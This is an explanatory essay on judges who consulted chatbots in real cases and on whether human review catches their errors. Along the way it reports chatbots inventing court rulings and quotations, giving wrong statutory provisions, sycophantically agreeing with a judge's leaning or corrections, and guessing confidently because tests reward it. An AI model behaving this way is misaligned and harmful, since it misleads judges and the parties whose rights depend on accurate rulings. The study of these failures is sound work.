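# Judges Who Consult AI Chatbots, and What Their Cases Show About Human Oversight

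## What it means for a judge to supervise a chatbot

Since 2023, judges in many countries have put questions from live cases to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which were not built or tested for courts. Judges have asked about bail, sentences and the meaning of words, and some have used the answers to draft rulings. Courts that defend the practice usually say it is safe because a human judge makes the decision. This arrangement is commonly called a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must review the machine's output before it takes effect. The protection it gives depends on what that person can notice.

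A dispute over a trampoline shows one such review in detail. James Snell installed an in-ground trampoline with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap. After a lawsuit over a child's injury, his insurer refused to pay, and the two sides disputed whether the work was "landscaping", a word the policy used but did not define. The Eleventh Circuit (2024), a US federal appeals court, ruled for the insurer on a different ground, because Snell had said in his insurance application that he did no work on recreational or playground equipment. But one of the judges, Kevin Newsom, had already spent hours on the word, and he described his process in a separate opinion. He could not settle the question with dictionaries. When he looked at photographs of the site, he felt that the work was not landscaping, but he could not justify the feeling. He wondered aloud what ChatGPT would say, and his clerk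 asked it about the word's ordinary meaning.

The answer described landscaping as work on the visible features of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes", with paths and fences among the examples. Newsom distrusted it because it matched his own sense of the word. He and his clerk then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. ChatGPT's reply began with yes and gave reasons, while the reply from Google's Bard was more equivocal. Newsom printed the questions and answers in an appendix, and his view on whether courts should use such tools to interpret texts was "a pretty firm 'maybe'". He had time, a clerk and a second chatbot, and in the end he did not need the answer. More than a year earlier, a Colombian judge had quoted ChatGPT in a ruling with more at stake.

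### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

A language model, the program underneath a chatbot, handles text in pieces that are roughly words or parts of words. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each piece that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Training sets those probabilities in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by processing an enormous sample of it. Newsom cites a figure of about 400 to 500 billion words for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In post-training, the company adjusts the model further, partly by having people compare answers and mark the ones they prefer.

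Newsom relied on pretraining, which he said produces a statistical "map" of how people use language. Such a map would be decent evidence of ordinary meaning. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted in The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026), calls it a mistake to treat ChatGPT as "a lookup engine for American English", because that ignores how companies train and tune the models to give the kind of output Newsom got. Ho seems right, because the chatbot's "yes" to the trampoline question reflects both how people write about gardens and what raters liked to read, and a judge cannot tell from the answer how much each contributed.

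Neither stage checks whether a statement is true, unless the product adds a search. The chatbot can therefore produce a hallucination, which is fluent but false output, such as a citation to a case that does not exist. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that a leading open model, asked for the first author's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

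Their explanation starts from an easier task than writing, which is sorting plausible statements into valid ones and errors. They prove that a model which sorts badly must also write falsehoods:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of false statements the model generates, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is its error rate when sorting an even mix of valid and false statements. |V| and |E| count the valid statements and the plausible false ones, and δ measures miscalibration, which is small after pretraining. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is close to zero. If the model can only guess which birthdays are valid, err_iiv is near one half and nearly everything it writes on the subject will be false. A related bound is easier to use. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect the pretrained model to get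 at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

A case citation, like a birthday, is an arbitrary fact in a regular format. A model can easily reproduce the format (two names, a volume, a page, a year), but it can't infer from the format which page belongs to which names, and an obscure ruling may appear in the training text once or never.

Post-training teaches models to say "I don't know" to some extent. But Kalai and colleagues point out that most of the tests developers use to rank models give one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores better on average than admitting uncertainty. Raters also encourage this. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. As a result, a chatbot's answer to a judge sounds as confident when the case it cites is invented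 as when the case is real.

### Court assistants and risk scores

A purpose-built court assistant is a chatbot adapted for judges, usually by linking it to a database of real statutes and rulings. The *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), from the Council of Europe commission CEPEJ, advise courts to prefer such tools, with built-in checks of citations against official registers, because a generic product without a verified legal database is more likely to invent law. The database makes a chatbot less likely to cite cases that do not exist, but it does less to prevent citations of real cases that are irrelevant or have since been overturned. Ho and his co-author warn that deciding which legal sources to retrieve is itself difficult.

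Much of the older research on judges and algorithms concerns statistical risk scores, which take fixed inputs about a person, such as age and past arrests, and return a number that stands for the chance of some future event. COMPAS, a commercial product that some American judges see at sentencing, is the best-known example. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied another, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, which gives child-welfare hotline workers a score from 1 to 20 for each report of neglect or abuse. When a fault corrupted some of the tool's inputs, the researchers could recalculate what each score should have been. No one can do that for the trampoline answer. A chatbot takes any question in any wording, its replies may differ from one run to the next, and it gives reasons along with its conclusion.

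### What judges decide, and who writes it down

In a bail decision, a judge determines whether someone who has been charged but not yet convicted waits for trial at home or in jail, and on what conditions. The judge has to predict whether the accused will come back to court and whether they will commit an offence in the meantime. In sentencing, the judge chooses a punishment after conviction, normally from a range that a statute allows. In bail, sentencing and civil disputes such as Snell's, the judge usually issues an order, often with written reasons.

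Judges were supervising other people's drafts long before chatbots existed. A law clerk, often a recent graduate who works for one judge, researches the law and drafts opinions. Interns, some of them still students, do similar work with less experience. A judge can ask a clerk where a case came from, and the clerk, unlike a chatbot, has a career that depends on the answer. But the judge may not realise that a chatbot wrote part of a draft. If an intern pastes in a paragraph from a chatbot and a clerk polishes it, the judge reviews what looks like the clerk's work.

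A losing party may appeal. The reviewing court generally works from the written record, looks mainly for errors of law, and gives the first judge considerable deference on facts and on the length of a sentence. It does not review rulings that no one appeals.

These tasks differ in whether anyone can check the answer when it is given. A judge can confirm that a cited case exists by searching a database for a few minutes. De-Arteaga and colleagues call tasks with a knowable truth diagnostic and forecasts of behaviour prognostic. Bail decisions are prognostic. A prison sentence may have no single right answer, so it is much less clear what it means for a judge to catch an error in its length than in a citation.

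### Errors in the reader and errors in the answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or to miss what it leaves out, when other available evidence should prompt a correction. Suppose a chatbot's summary of a bail file lists two missed hearings, but the court record shows that the accused attended both. A judge who jails him because of the summary makes what psychologists call a commission error. If the summary omits a letter from his employer and the judge never opens the file, the judge makes an omission error. Experimenters measure over-reliance as the share of wrong advice that people accept.

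Anchoring is the influence of a first number or draft on a later judgment, even when that number or draft carries no information. Suppose a chatbot proposes eight years for a burglary. The judge sees that the figure is based on a more serious offence, rejects it, and settles on five years when she would otherwise have given three. A warning against trusting chatbots would not have helped her, because she didn't accept the chatbot's advice.

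Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give the answer the user seems to want. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarizes research that identifies post-training as one source, because human raters prefer responses that agree with them. A sycophantic chatbot would agree with a judge who says she is inclined to refuse bail and asks whether that is sound, and would also agree with a colleague who has the same file but is inclined to grant it.

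Framing means the facts, labels and assumptions that a question's wording gives the model. It affects the answer even when the wording doesn't hint at which answer the asker prefers. Newsom's clerk asked whether installing a trampoline is landscaping. If the clerk had asked whether it is the installation of playground equipment, it is at least as easy to imagine the model answering yes, and Snell would lose under that label.

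Researchers could test for each of these effects with a different experiment. For sycophancy, they would keep the facts the same and reverse the judge's stated leaning. For framing, they would leave out the leaning and relabel the facts. Anchoring would show if the sentences judges impose move towards a number they know is meaningless, and automation bias if judges follow wrong advice despite having a document in front of them that contradicts it. In practice these effects combine. For example, when a judge asks a leading question, the chatbot can repeat her own view in fluent prose, and she can mistake it for a second opinion.

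### The conditions for working oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four things a person needs to reduce risk when overseeing a machine: causal power over the outcome, "epistemic access" (enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and what would avert it), self-control, which includes being able to keep paying attention, and fitting intentions. In a courtroom, this means the judge must be able to detect an error, have the time and a reason to look for one, and be able to override the answer. Two further conditions matter for courts. The judge must form a view of the case independently of the chatbot's advice, since otherwise she has nothing to compare the advice with. She must also leave a record of what she asked and what the chatbot answered, so that the parties and a reviewing court can check it.

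Judges meet one condition of oversight, the power to override, more fully than the others. The Allegheny workers needed a supervisor's approval to set aside the highest scores, whereas CEPEJ wants judges to be free to depart from a chatbot's suggestion without explaining why. When a court answers criticism by pointing out that a human decided, it shows that this condition was met, but not that the others were.

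Time is a weaker point. Ben Green of the University of Michigan, quoted in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025), said that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. Research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues finds that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance. It also finds that social accountability reduces automation bias, which gives some hope for judges, who sign their rulings in public. Newsom did well on most counts. He had read the dictionaries and looked at the photographs before anyone opened ChatGPT, and his appendix lets others repeat the exercise.

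### Green's critique and the replies to it

Green (2021) doubts that people meet such conditions often enough for governments to base policy on them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examines 41 policies from around the world and finds two faults. First, the policies assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but the evidence suggests that they mostly cannot. Second, as a result, human review makes faulty tools look acceptable and lets vendors and agencies escape blame for the harm those tools do.

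The Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State v. Loomis* (2016) illustrates the reasoning Green criticizes. The court allowed judges to use COMPAS at sentencing as "merely one tool", accepting some parts and rejecting others. That freedom protects a defendant only if judges can tell which parts to reject. Green would instead put the burden on institutions before an algorithm is adopted. An agency would first have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and the public would then have to review and approve that justification and evidence. A judge who opens a free chatbot account bypasses both stages because no agency has adopted the chatbot.

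The best empirical reply to Green's pessimism comes from the Allegheny fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen. In real decisions about families, workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval. The errors were often mild, however, and the workers could check the score against the call they had taken and the family's records. A judge who has read the file before consulting a chatbot is in a similar position, but Green's pessimism fits her much better if she has read only the chatbot's summary. Judges have also responded unevenly to faulty advice. In a Maryland study that De-Arteaga and colleagues describe, human mistakes had produced wrong sentencing recommendations, and judges tended to discount the ones that were too high but follow the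 ones that were too low for violent offences.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine roles that a human in the loop may play, and correcting errors is only one kind. Others include giving reasons, respecting the dignity of the person affected, carrying responsibility and slowing things down. A judge may be worth having for those purposes even if she catches few mistakes. I think this is correct, but a court that relies on this argument is defending the judge's presence as legitimate and can no longer offer it as proof that the answer is accurate. Giving someone responsibility without control also does harm. *Humans in the Loop* describes how the US Navy charged a destroyer's captain with homicide after a collision in which a confusing steering system played a large part, and then bought more of a modified version of the system.

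Michigan once ran a system that accused people of unemployment-benefit fraud. An audit found that 93% of its fully automated accusations were wrong, as were 44% of those a human had reviewed. If the two groups of cases were comparable, human review seems to have improved accuracy, but it still left an intolerable number of false accusations.

### A model of successive checks

Green and his critics disagree mostly about a quantity, the share of errors that the human catches, and simple arithmetic shows how much hangs on it. Let e be the share of a chatbot's answers that are false, d1 the share of false answers that the judge detects, a the share of rulings that someone appeals, and d2 the share of the remaining false answers that the reviewing court detects in the rulings it hears. If the checks are independent of one another, the chance that an answer is false and survives is

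e × (1 − d1) × (1 − a × d2)

The values below are illustrative; they are not measurements of any court.

| Scenario | e | d1 | a | d2 | False answers surviving per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 27.6 |
| Reviewing court misses nothing | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 27.0 |
| Twice as many appeals | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 25.2 |
| Judge misses half as many | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 13.8 |
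| Better model, less careful judge | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 32.2 |

At the starting point, the chatbot gives 100 false answers in 1,000. The judge stops 70 of them, and appeals remove fewer than three of the other 30. Even a perfect reviewing court could not remove more than three, because nine rulings in ten never reach it, so nearly all the protection comes from the first judge. The last row shows that a more accurate model can lead to more errors in rulings. The model's error rate halves, but the judge becomes less careful and more false answers get through than before. The risk also grows with the number of answers a ruling relies on. If a ruling relies on ten answers, each with a 3% chance of being false and getting past the judge, the chance that it contains at least one such error before any appeal is about 26%.

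The model's most generous assumption is that the judge and the reviewing court catch errors independently. Suppose that half of the false answers are crude (the case does not exist) and half are subtle (the case exists but does not support the point). The judge catches 95% of the crude ones and 45% of the subtle ones, or 70% overall. The reviewing court would catch all the crude ones and 60% of the subtle ones, or 80% overall. But of the 30 false answers that get past the judge, an average of 27.5 are subtle, so the reviewing court would catch only 19, or 63%. If every ruling were appealed, 11 false answers per 1,000 would survive, rather than the 6 that the formula predicts. If the reviewing court's clerks put the same question to the same chatbot and trusted the reply, their check might add nothing.

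Sycophancy makes the chatbot's errors more likely to be ones the judge will miss. If 40 of the 100 false answers fit her first impression and she catches 40% of those, while 60 contradict it and she catches 90% of those, she stops 70 in all. If the chatbot then picks up her leaning from the way she asks, so that 80 of the 100 fit her impression, she stops only 50, although the chatbot is wrong no more often and she checks just as carefully.

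## Judges who said openly that they had asked a chatbot

Juan Manuel Padilla, a Colombian judge, decided an appeal about an autistic boy's medical fees on January 30, 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The boy's mother had brought a *tutela*, a fast constitutional action that protects fundamental rights, because she could not afford the fees her health insurer charged for his therapy or the cost of getting him there. A first judge ruled for her, and the insurer appealed. Padilla upheld that ruling in *Sentencia No. 032* (2023) of the Juzgado 1º Laboral del Circuito de Cartagena. Towards the end of the judgment, he included four questions he had asked ChatGPT and its answers.

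Judges on four continents made similar disclosures over the next two and a half years. They had asked chatbots about very different things, but nearly all said that the chatbot had not made the decision.

### Padilla's four questions

Padilla asked the chatbot whether an autistic minor is exempt from fees for therapy, whether courts should grant a tutela in such cases, whether the fee is a barrier to health care, and whether the Constitutional Court had ruled favourably in similar cases. Three of the four answers began with yes. The chatbot answered that a court would probably grant the tutela if the fee harmed the child's right to health, but that each case depends on its facts.

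Before these exchanges appear in the text, Padilla stated his conclusion, listed the applicable articles of the constitution and described a 2016 Constitutional Court ruling against the same insurer on similar facts. He also found that the insurer had not rebutted the mother's account of her poverty. He then wrote that he would extend his arguments with artificial intelligence to save drafting time, in no way to replace the judge's decision, and that he would check the chatbot's information first.

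ChatGPT also supplied a reason that Padilla had not given. Padilla waived the fees because the family could not pay them. The chatbot's first answer was that Colombian law exempts all minors diagnosed with autism, under Law 1753 of 2015. That rule is broader, since it would also cover a rich family. The answer is also the only passage in his reasons that directly addresses the insurer's argument on appeal, that the boy's diagnosis did not put him in an exempt group. Padilla wrote that he was adding the chatbot's text to the grounds of the decision.

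Juan David Gutiérrez, who teaches public policy at Universidad del Rosario in Bogotá, examined the ruling in Verfassungsblog's *ChatGPT in Colombian Courts* (2023). He considered the law ChatGPT cited only tangentially relevant and found no trace of the checking Padilla had promised. He also put the same four questions to ChatGPT and got slightly different answers, which is normal. But when he asked for Constitutional Court rulings that supported the answers, ChatGPT invented the facts and reasoning of one ruling and cited another that does not exist. Padilla had asked whether favourable rulings existed but not which ones, so he did not discover this problem.

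Padilla told a radio interviewer that a clerk could have given him the same text. That may be true of the wording, but he could also have asked the clerk to show him the article of Law 1753.

### Other disclosures in Latin America

Ten days after Padilla's ruling, another Colombian magistrate, María Victoria Quiñones, quoted ChatGPT in an order about a hearing she planned to hold in virtual reality. She had asked it what an avatar is and how to verify who is behind one. *Judges and Magistrates in Peru and Mexico Have ChatGPT Fever* (Gutiérrez, 2023) describes two more cases from late March. In one, a Peruvian judge dividing child support between two parents wrote that, with ChatGPT's assistance, he would apply a mathematical proportion to their incomes. He included a link to his chat, which nobody else could open, but did not print his question or the answer.

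Reyes Rodríguez Mondragón, who presided over the senior chamber of Mexico's federal electoral tribunal, read ChatGPT's answers aloud from his phone during a hearing about party advertisements that used the phrase "you know who". ChatGPT answered that in Mexican politics the phrase means President López Obrador. Rodríguez wanted to show how easily the lower court could have examined the phrase's context. His colleague José Luis Vargas hoped this was an isolated example and said he would worry if the tribunal began basing rulings on ChatGPT's answers.

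In a Bolivian case from April 2023, by contrast, the judges asked before they ruled. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in the courtroom*, constitutional judges consulted ChatGPT during an online hearing about three journalists who had posted photos of a victim of violence. They asked whether there was a "legitimate public interest" in posting pictures of a woman "showing parts of her body" without her consent. The answer was that this violated her privacy and dignity, and the judges ordered the photos removed. But the journalists' lawyer, Raquel Guerrero, maintained that the woman had given permission and later denied doing so. The judges assumed in their question that she had not, and so decided the disputed fact against the journalists before they had ChatGPT's answer. According to the court record, ChatGPT does not replace the decisions of jurists and can help to "clarify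 certain concepts".

### Two bail orders in one week

On March 27, 2023, Justice Anoop Chitkara of the High Court of Punjab and Haryana refused bail to a man accused of joining an attack with sharp weapons that killed one person and maimed another (*Jaswinder Singh @ Jassi v. State of Punjab and another*, 2023). Under the heading "Reasoning", he cited the evidence against the accused and two earlier cases of attempted murder, and wrote that someone who appears to have acted with cruelty should not ordinarily get bail. In a shorter part headed "Post-reasoning", he wrote that he wanted to assess the worldwide view, and gave the question he had typed into ChatGPT: "What is the jurisprudence on bail when the assailants assaulted with cruelty?"

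The two-paragraph answer did not mention any case, statute or country. According to the answer, the law depends on the jurisdiction, and a judge "may be less inclined to grant bail" in a violent case involving cruelty, but such defendants may still get bail if they are neither dangerous nor likely to flee. Chitkara added that his reference to ChatGPT was not an opinion on the merits and that the trial court should disregard it.

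SCC Online's *ChatGPTfication of the Judicial Process* asked why Chitkara consulted a chatbot if he had already decided to refuse bail. Chitkara later explained, according to The Christian Science Monitor, that he had not relied on ChatGPT for the ruling but had wondered whether he was leaning too heavily on his own "consistent view" of cruelty.

This is a good reason to seek a second opinion, but it is hard to reconcile with the heading "Post-reasoning". If Chitkara would have reconsidered after being told that courts elsewhere treat cruelty as irrelevant to bail, the query was part of his reasoning. If he would have signed the same order anyway, the query could not have settled his doubt. The answer he received was too general to help, because it was compatible with both granting and refusing bail. His question also stated as fact that the assailants had acted with cruelty, which the trial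 had yet to establish.

Two days later Judge Muhammad Amir Munir of the Additional District & Sessions Court in Phalia, Pakistan, granted pre-arrest bail to a 13-year-old accused of attempting to rape a younger boy. His order in *The State v. AM* (2023) first gives ten reasons, including an unexplained two-day delay in reporting the incident, the accused boy's clean record and a dispute between the two families. He then printed his whole conversation with GPT-4, which he called an experiment. He wrote that his decision rested on the "application of traditional judicial mind" and not on the chatbot's answers. Dawn's *What judge's experiment with GPT4 tells us about applications for AI* (2023) reported that he asked his questions after compiling the order.

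The conversation is the most revealing document in this group because it shows a judge catching errors. Munir corrected the chatbot on three points of law: the age at which Pakistani law treats a child as having sufficient understanding, the section of the juvenile justice statute that deals with bail, and the section of the criminal procedure code that deals with bail before arrest. Each time, the chatbot apologized and agreed. Munir wrote, "You are quite smart at corrections. I am impressed," although he had made all three corrections himself. A judge who did not already know these provisions would have received the wrong ones in equally fluent prose.

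Between the second and third corrections, Munir asked for help deciding the case and listed his own findings: the delay was unexplained, and the accused was 13, had no record, and was unlikely to flee, reoffend or tamper with evidence. The chatbot repeated these points and concluded that a court might be inclined to grant bail. When he asked about the benefits of refusing bail, it listed public safety, the protection of the investigation and deterrence. When he asked which answer was better, it would not choose. The conversation therefore gave him arguments for either order, and the chatbot's answer matched his decision when he had supplied only facts that favoured that decision.

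He found the answers impressive and "based on correct appreciation of the settled law in Pakistan", which is hard to reconcile with his three corrections. But in Courting the Law's *Playing with Fire*, the Pakistani lawyer Aimen Taimur called the answers vague and not much different from the results of a simple Google search.

News sites soon reported that ChatGPT had decided a Pakistani case. Soch Fact Check obtained the order and rated the story false, quoting Munir's statements that the decision was his. The correction was fair, since the news sites had misdescribed the order, and some even called it a contract dispute. But a fact-checker can learn from the order only what Munir wrote about his decision, not how he made it. Such descriptions can also be unclear. Writing about Munir's earlier civil case over a petrol pump, Iqbal (2023) says in *AI in Pakistani courts of law* that the court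 used GPT-4 "to formulate the decision" and, a few lines later, that GPT-4 did not influence the judgment.

### Word meanings and common knowledge

Judge Newsom's trampoline opinion, in *Snell*, was more cautious than any of these. He returned to the subject a few months later in *United States v. Deleon* (2024), another Eleventh Circuit case. Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier during a robbery but had not touched the cashier. Federal sentencing rules recommend a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone, and the court's earlier decisions required the panel to apply the increase. Newsom agreed with the result but wrote separately about what the phrase ordinarily means. Dictionaries define the two words individually, and he thought a language model might do better with the whole phrase.

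Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the ordinary meaning of the phrase. When he repeated a question, the answer changed slightly, so he asked each model ten times. The thirty answers varied in length and wording but shared the core idea of limiting a person's movement by bodily force or a device such as handcuffs. He did not regard the variation as a defect because he thought thirty people stopped in the street would not have given identical definitions either.

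Daniel Ho objects that a chatbot is not a lookup engine for American English. In his two opinions, Newsom answered doubts of this kind by saying that judges should ask several models, repeat the question, publish what they asked, and treat the replies as one aid among others, such as dictionaries. This only partly meets Ho's objection. Repetition helps with random variation, since ten runs will probably expose an odd answer that appears one time in ten. But Ho's point concerns how companies train and tune their models, and tuning can push all the answers the same way. A more direct test would put the same question to a representative sample of people and compare their answers with the models'. Publishing the questions is the most useful part of Newsom's method because it lets someone else run that test.

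In *Ross v. United States* (2025), three judges of the District of Columbia Court of Appeals discussed judges' use of chatbots. Niya Ross had left her dog in a parked car, with the windows open a few inches, for well over an hour on a day when the temperature reached 98°F. A trial judge convicted her of animal cruelty, but two of the three appeals judges reversed the conviction. Prosecutors had not shown how hot the car was or that the dog had symptoms of heat distress, and the majority held that common knowledge could not make up for the missing evidence.

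Judge Deahl dissented. To check his claim about common knowledge, he asked ChatGPT whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for an hour and twenty minutes in those conditions. The answer was yes, "very harmful". He had each of his three law clerks ask the same question, and each got an unequivocal yes followed by slightly different wording. He then asked about the facts of a 1970 case in which the court had reversed a conviction for leaving a German shepherd outside for five hours at 25°F, and the answer amounted to "it depends".

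The second question made this a better test than most of the others here because it showed that ChatGPT does not simply condemn any treatment of a dog that sounds unkind. Deahl conceded that ChatGPT is a poor measure of common knowledge, since it can name the forty-first element of the periodic table (niobium) and most people cannot. He argued only that a belief is more likely to be common knowledge if it is true. The majority thought that Ross had parked under a tree and that the shade might have kept the car tolerable, while Deahl had studied the video and thought there was hardly any shade. His question to ChatGPT mentioned the open windows but not the shade, so the answer was based on his version of the facts.

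The majority replied with a test based on an earlier case, in which the court had held that prosecutors failed to prove that a ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid was worth more than $1,000. The majority asked ChatGPT what such a car would have been worth, and the answer was $3,000 to $5,000. If ChatGPT's confidence were a guide to legal proof, the court would have decided that case the other way. Deahl then asked ChatGPT whether the car was worth more than $1,000 "beyond a reasonable doubt." The answer was that it probably was, but that certainty depended on its condition and mileage. When he asked the dog question the same way, the answer was still yes.

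Deahl was right to use the same wording for both cases, and the majority was right that a plain question about value does not yield an answer about proof. Neither side changed its vote. Judge Howard, who joined the majority, wrote separately to praise both colleagues for using the tool to think harder about the case without any "delegation of decision-making". He worried more about confidentiality, because his court names the judges on a panel only a week before argument. A judge who uploads the briefs before then to a chatbot that keeps user data might reveal who is on the panel.

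### A tribunal judge who used AI for summaries

Later in 2025, Christopher McNall, a British judge who hears tax disputes in the First-tier Tribunal, used AI for summaries, as in Howard's example. In *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025) he disclosed that he had summarised the parties' documents with Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which the judiciary makes available to judges on its own system. He treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He did no legal research with the tool, and he wrote that he had weighed the arguments entirely himself. He said the case suited this approach because it was a procedural application, he decided it on written submissions without a hearing, and he did not have to judge whether anyone was telling the truth.

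McNall's disclosure is narrower than Padilla's or Munir's, and it is easier to check in one respect because the parties wrote the submissions. They can see whether the decision misstates or omits one of their arguments, and they have good reason to look. Unlike Chitkara, McNall used the tool before he decided, so the summaries could affect what he noticed, and he could not say that the tool merely confirmed his view. His safeguard was to compare the summaries with the originals, but outsiders must rely on his account of how closely he did so. An omission, such as a missing paragraph from a long submission, is easy to overlook in a summary that reads well.

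### Testing the claim of confirmation

In their rulings, Padilla, Chitkara and Munir all gave their reasons before discussing the chatbot. The Corte Constitucional, in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), relied on that order when it found that Padilla had reached his decision before consulting ChatGPT. But judges normally present the law, then the facts, then the conclusion, however they arrived at it, so a judge who had started with ChatGPT could write the same document. The electronic signature on Padilla's ruling shows that he generated the file at 1:35 p.m. on January 31, but not when he typed his questions.

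Better evidence could come from a dated draft, saved in the court's document system before the first query, that already contained the outcome and reasons. Comparing it with the final ruling would show what changed. The chatbot account could also supply a full log with times, including questions the judge chose not to print. None of the 2023 rulings came with such a record, and nothing required the judges to keep one. *Artificial intelligence at the bench* (Socol de la Osa and Remolina, 2024) describes the use of chatbots by judges in Colombia, Peru, Mexico and India as ad hoc, with each judge acting alone and little guidance from regulators. A panel such as the one in *Ross* can partly substitute for such a record because colleagues discuss the case and read each other's drafts, so Howard was in a better position than any outsider to say that nobody had delegated the decision.

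Suppose that a complete record proved that the judge decided first. This would answer the accusation that a machine decided the case, but it would not show that the machine's agreement was worth anything. How much a second opinion should add to our confidence depends on how often it would have agreed with a mistake:

odds after = odds before × P(agrees | judge right) / P(agrees | judge wrong)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge is right on 80% of legal points of a certain kind, which is odds of 4 to 1. If a chatbot agrees with her 90% of the time when she is right and 30% of the time when she is wrong, its agreement raises the odds that she is right to 12 to 1, or about 92%. If it instead agrees with her 80% of the time when she is wrong, its agreement raises the odds only to 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. She may see the same answer on her screen in both cases, but in the second she learns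 almost nothing from it.

The second case may be closer to the truth in these rulings, because Munir's list of findings favoured bail and Chitkara's question described the attack as cruel. A chatbot that tends to follow such cues will support a judge's conclusion whether it is right or wrong. Munir's request for reasons to refuse bail was a better check on his decision than his request for help, because the answer could have included something he had overlooked.

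Rewording the question makes the problem worse. If a chatbot supports a mistaken view under 30% of possible wordings, and a judge tries three wordings that succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one answer supports her is about 66%. She might print only that answer because she sincerely thinks her other questions were badly worded, as Deahl thought of the majority's question about the car. Deahl and the majority printed or paraphrased what they asked, so readers can judge whether his rewording was fair. Readers of the Peruvian ruling cannot make a similar judgment, because it does not show what the chatbot was asked.

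A chatbot can also affect a ruling after the judge has decided the outcome. Padilla would have issued the same order without ChatGPT, as far as anyone can tell, but his stated grounds would have been different. The losing party uses a ruling's grounds to decide whether to appeal and what to argue, and later judges look to them for guidance. A judge with a lingering doubt, as Chitkara described his own, may also stop looking once a fluent answer seems to agree with him, and no log would record that.

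None of the judges in these cases reported that a chatbot had changed the outcome. That may be because it never happened, but a judge whose mind ChatGPT had changed would have had a strong reason not to say so, particularly after the reaction to Padilla, so we would expect the same record either way. For the same reason, these cases can't be used to estimate how often judges consult chatbots or how often the answers mislead them. The judges who disclosed their use were mostly experimenting in public, and some wanted to persuade colleagues. Munir, for example, sent his order to the Lahore High Court as a proposal for law reform. These judges may well have been more careful than those who use the same tools to get through a heavy caseload and do not mention it.

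Ho and Helena Lyng-Olsen, a former research fellow at Stanford, reviewed the use of AI in courts and found it already in administrative and judicial work. The Verge reported in January 2026 that most of this use attracts little notice. The Peruvian child-support ruling nearly went unnoticed too. Gutiérrez could discuss it only because the judge named ChatGPT in one sentence and added a footnote with a link that did not work for anyone else. Without that sentence and footnote, the ruling would have looked like an ordinary calculation.

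## Court orders withdrawn or challenged over invented law

In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew orders after lawyers in the cases found errors. Both judges later confirmed that someone on their staff had used a generative AI tool. Courts in Georgia and India have also dealt with orders that cite cases nobody can find. These failures are better documented than the disclosures of 2023 because a senator or a higher court looked into them.

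### Two drafts that skipped review

On June 30, 2025, the chambers of Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion refusing the drug company CorMedix's request to dismiss a lawsuit brought by investors. On July 22, the company's lawyers wrote to him about mistakes in the opinion. Senator Grassley (2025), who chairs the US Senate Judiciary Committee, summarized their complaints when he asked Neals for an explanation. The opinion attributed two quotes to the defendants that even the investors had not accused them of saying. It also quoted words that do not appear in the earlier rulings it cited, and reported that courts had refused to dismiss certain lawsuits when they had dismissed them.

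Neals removed the opinion from the public docket the day after he received the letter. In October, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without telling anyone. Both his chambers and the intern's law school banned this, but Neals had given his staff the rule only orally. His drafts normally go through several levels of review, including citation-checking software and clerks who verify its work. This early draft went onto the docket before that review. Neals called the release "human error" and has since put the ban in writing.

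The ban may have made the review harder, because an intern breaking the rule has a reason to hide where a paragraph came from, and a reviewer who believes nobody uses ChatGPT has less reason to suspect a quotation. Other judges and law professors criticized the ban more broadly in Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), arguing that courts have more to gain by embracing the technology.

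The cases cited in the CorMedix opinion were real, so searching for their names would not have revealed the errors. Someone had to read how each ruling ended. The errors reversed outcomes in ways that favoured Neals's decision to let the lawsuit continue. If the intern asked ChatGPT for cases in which courts had refused to dismiss, that framing could explain why the errors supported the decision, but the questions are not public.

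The second judge, Henry Wingate of Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order, which pauses something until the court can examine it properly. The July 20, 2025 order blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Judge in Mississippi Admits Staff Used AI to Draft Inaccurate Order* (2025). It named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties to the case and misquoted the statute. It also cited formal written statements by four people unconnected to the lawsuit, MeriTalk reported. The defendants asked for a correction, the plaintiffs did not object, and Wingate replaced the order on July 23. Reuters reported in early August that he would not explain the errors. He explained them in October, after Grassley had written to him as well.

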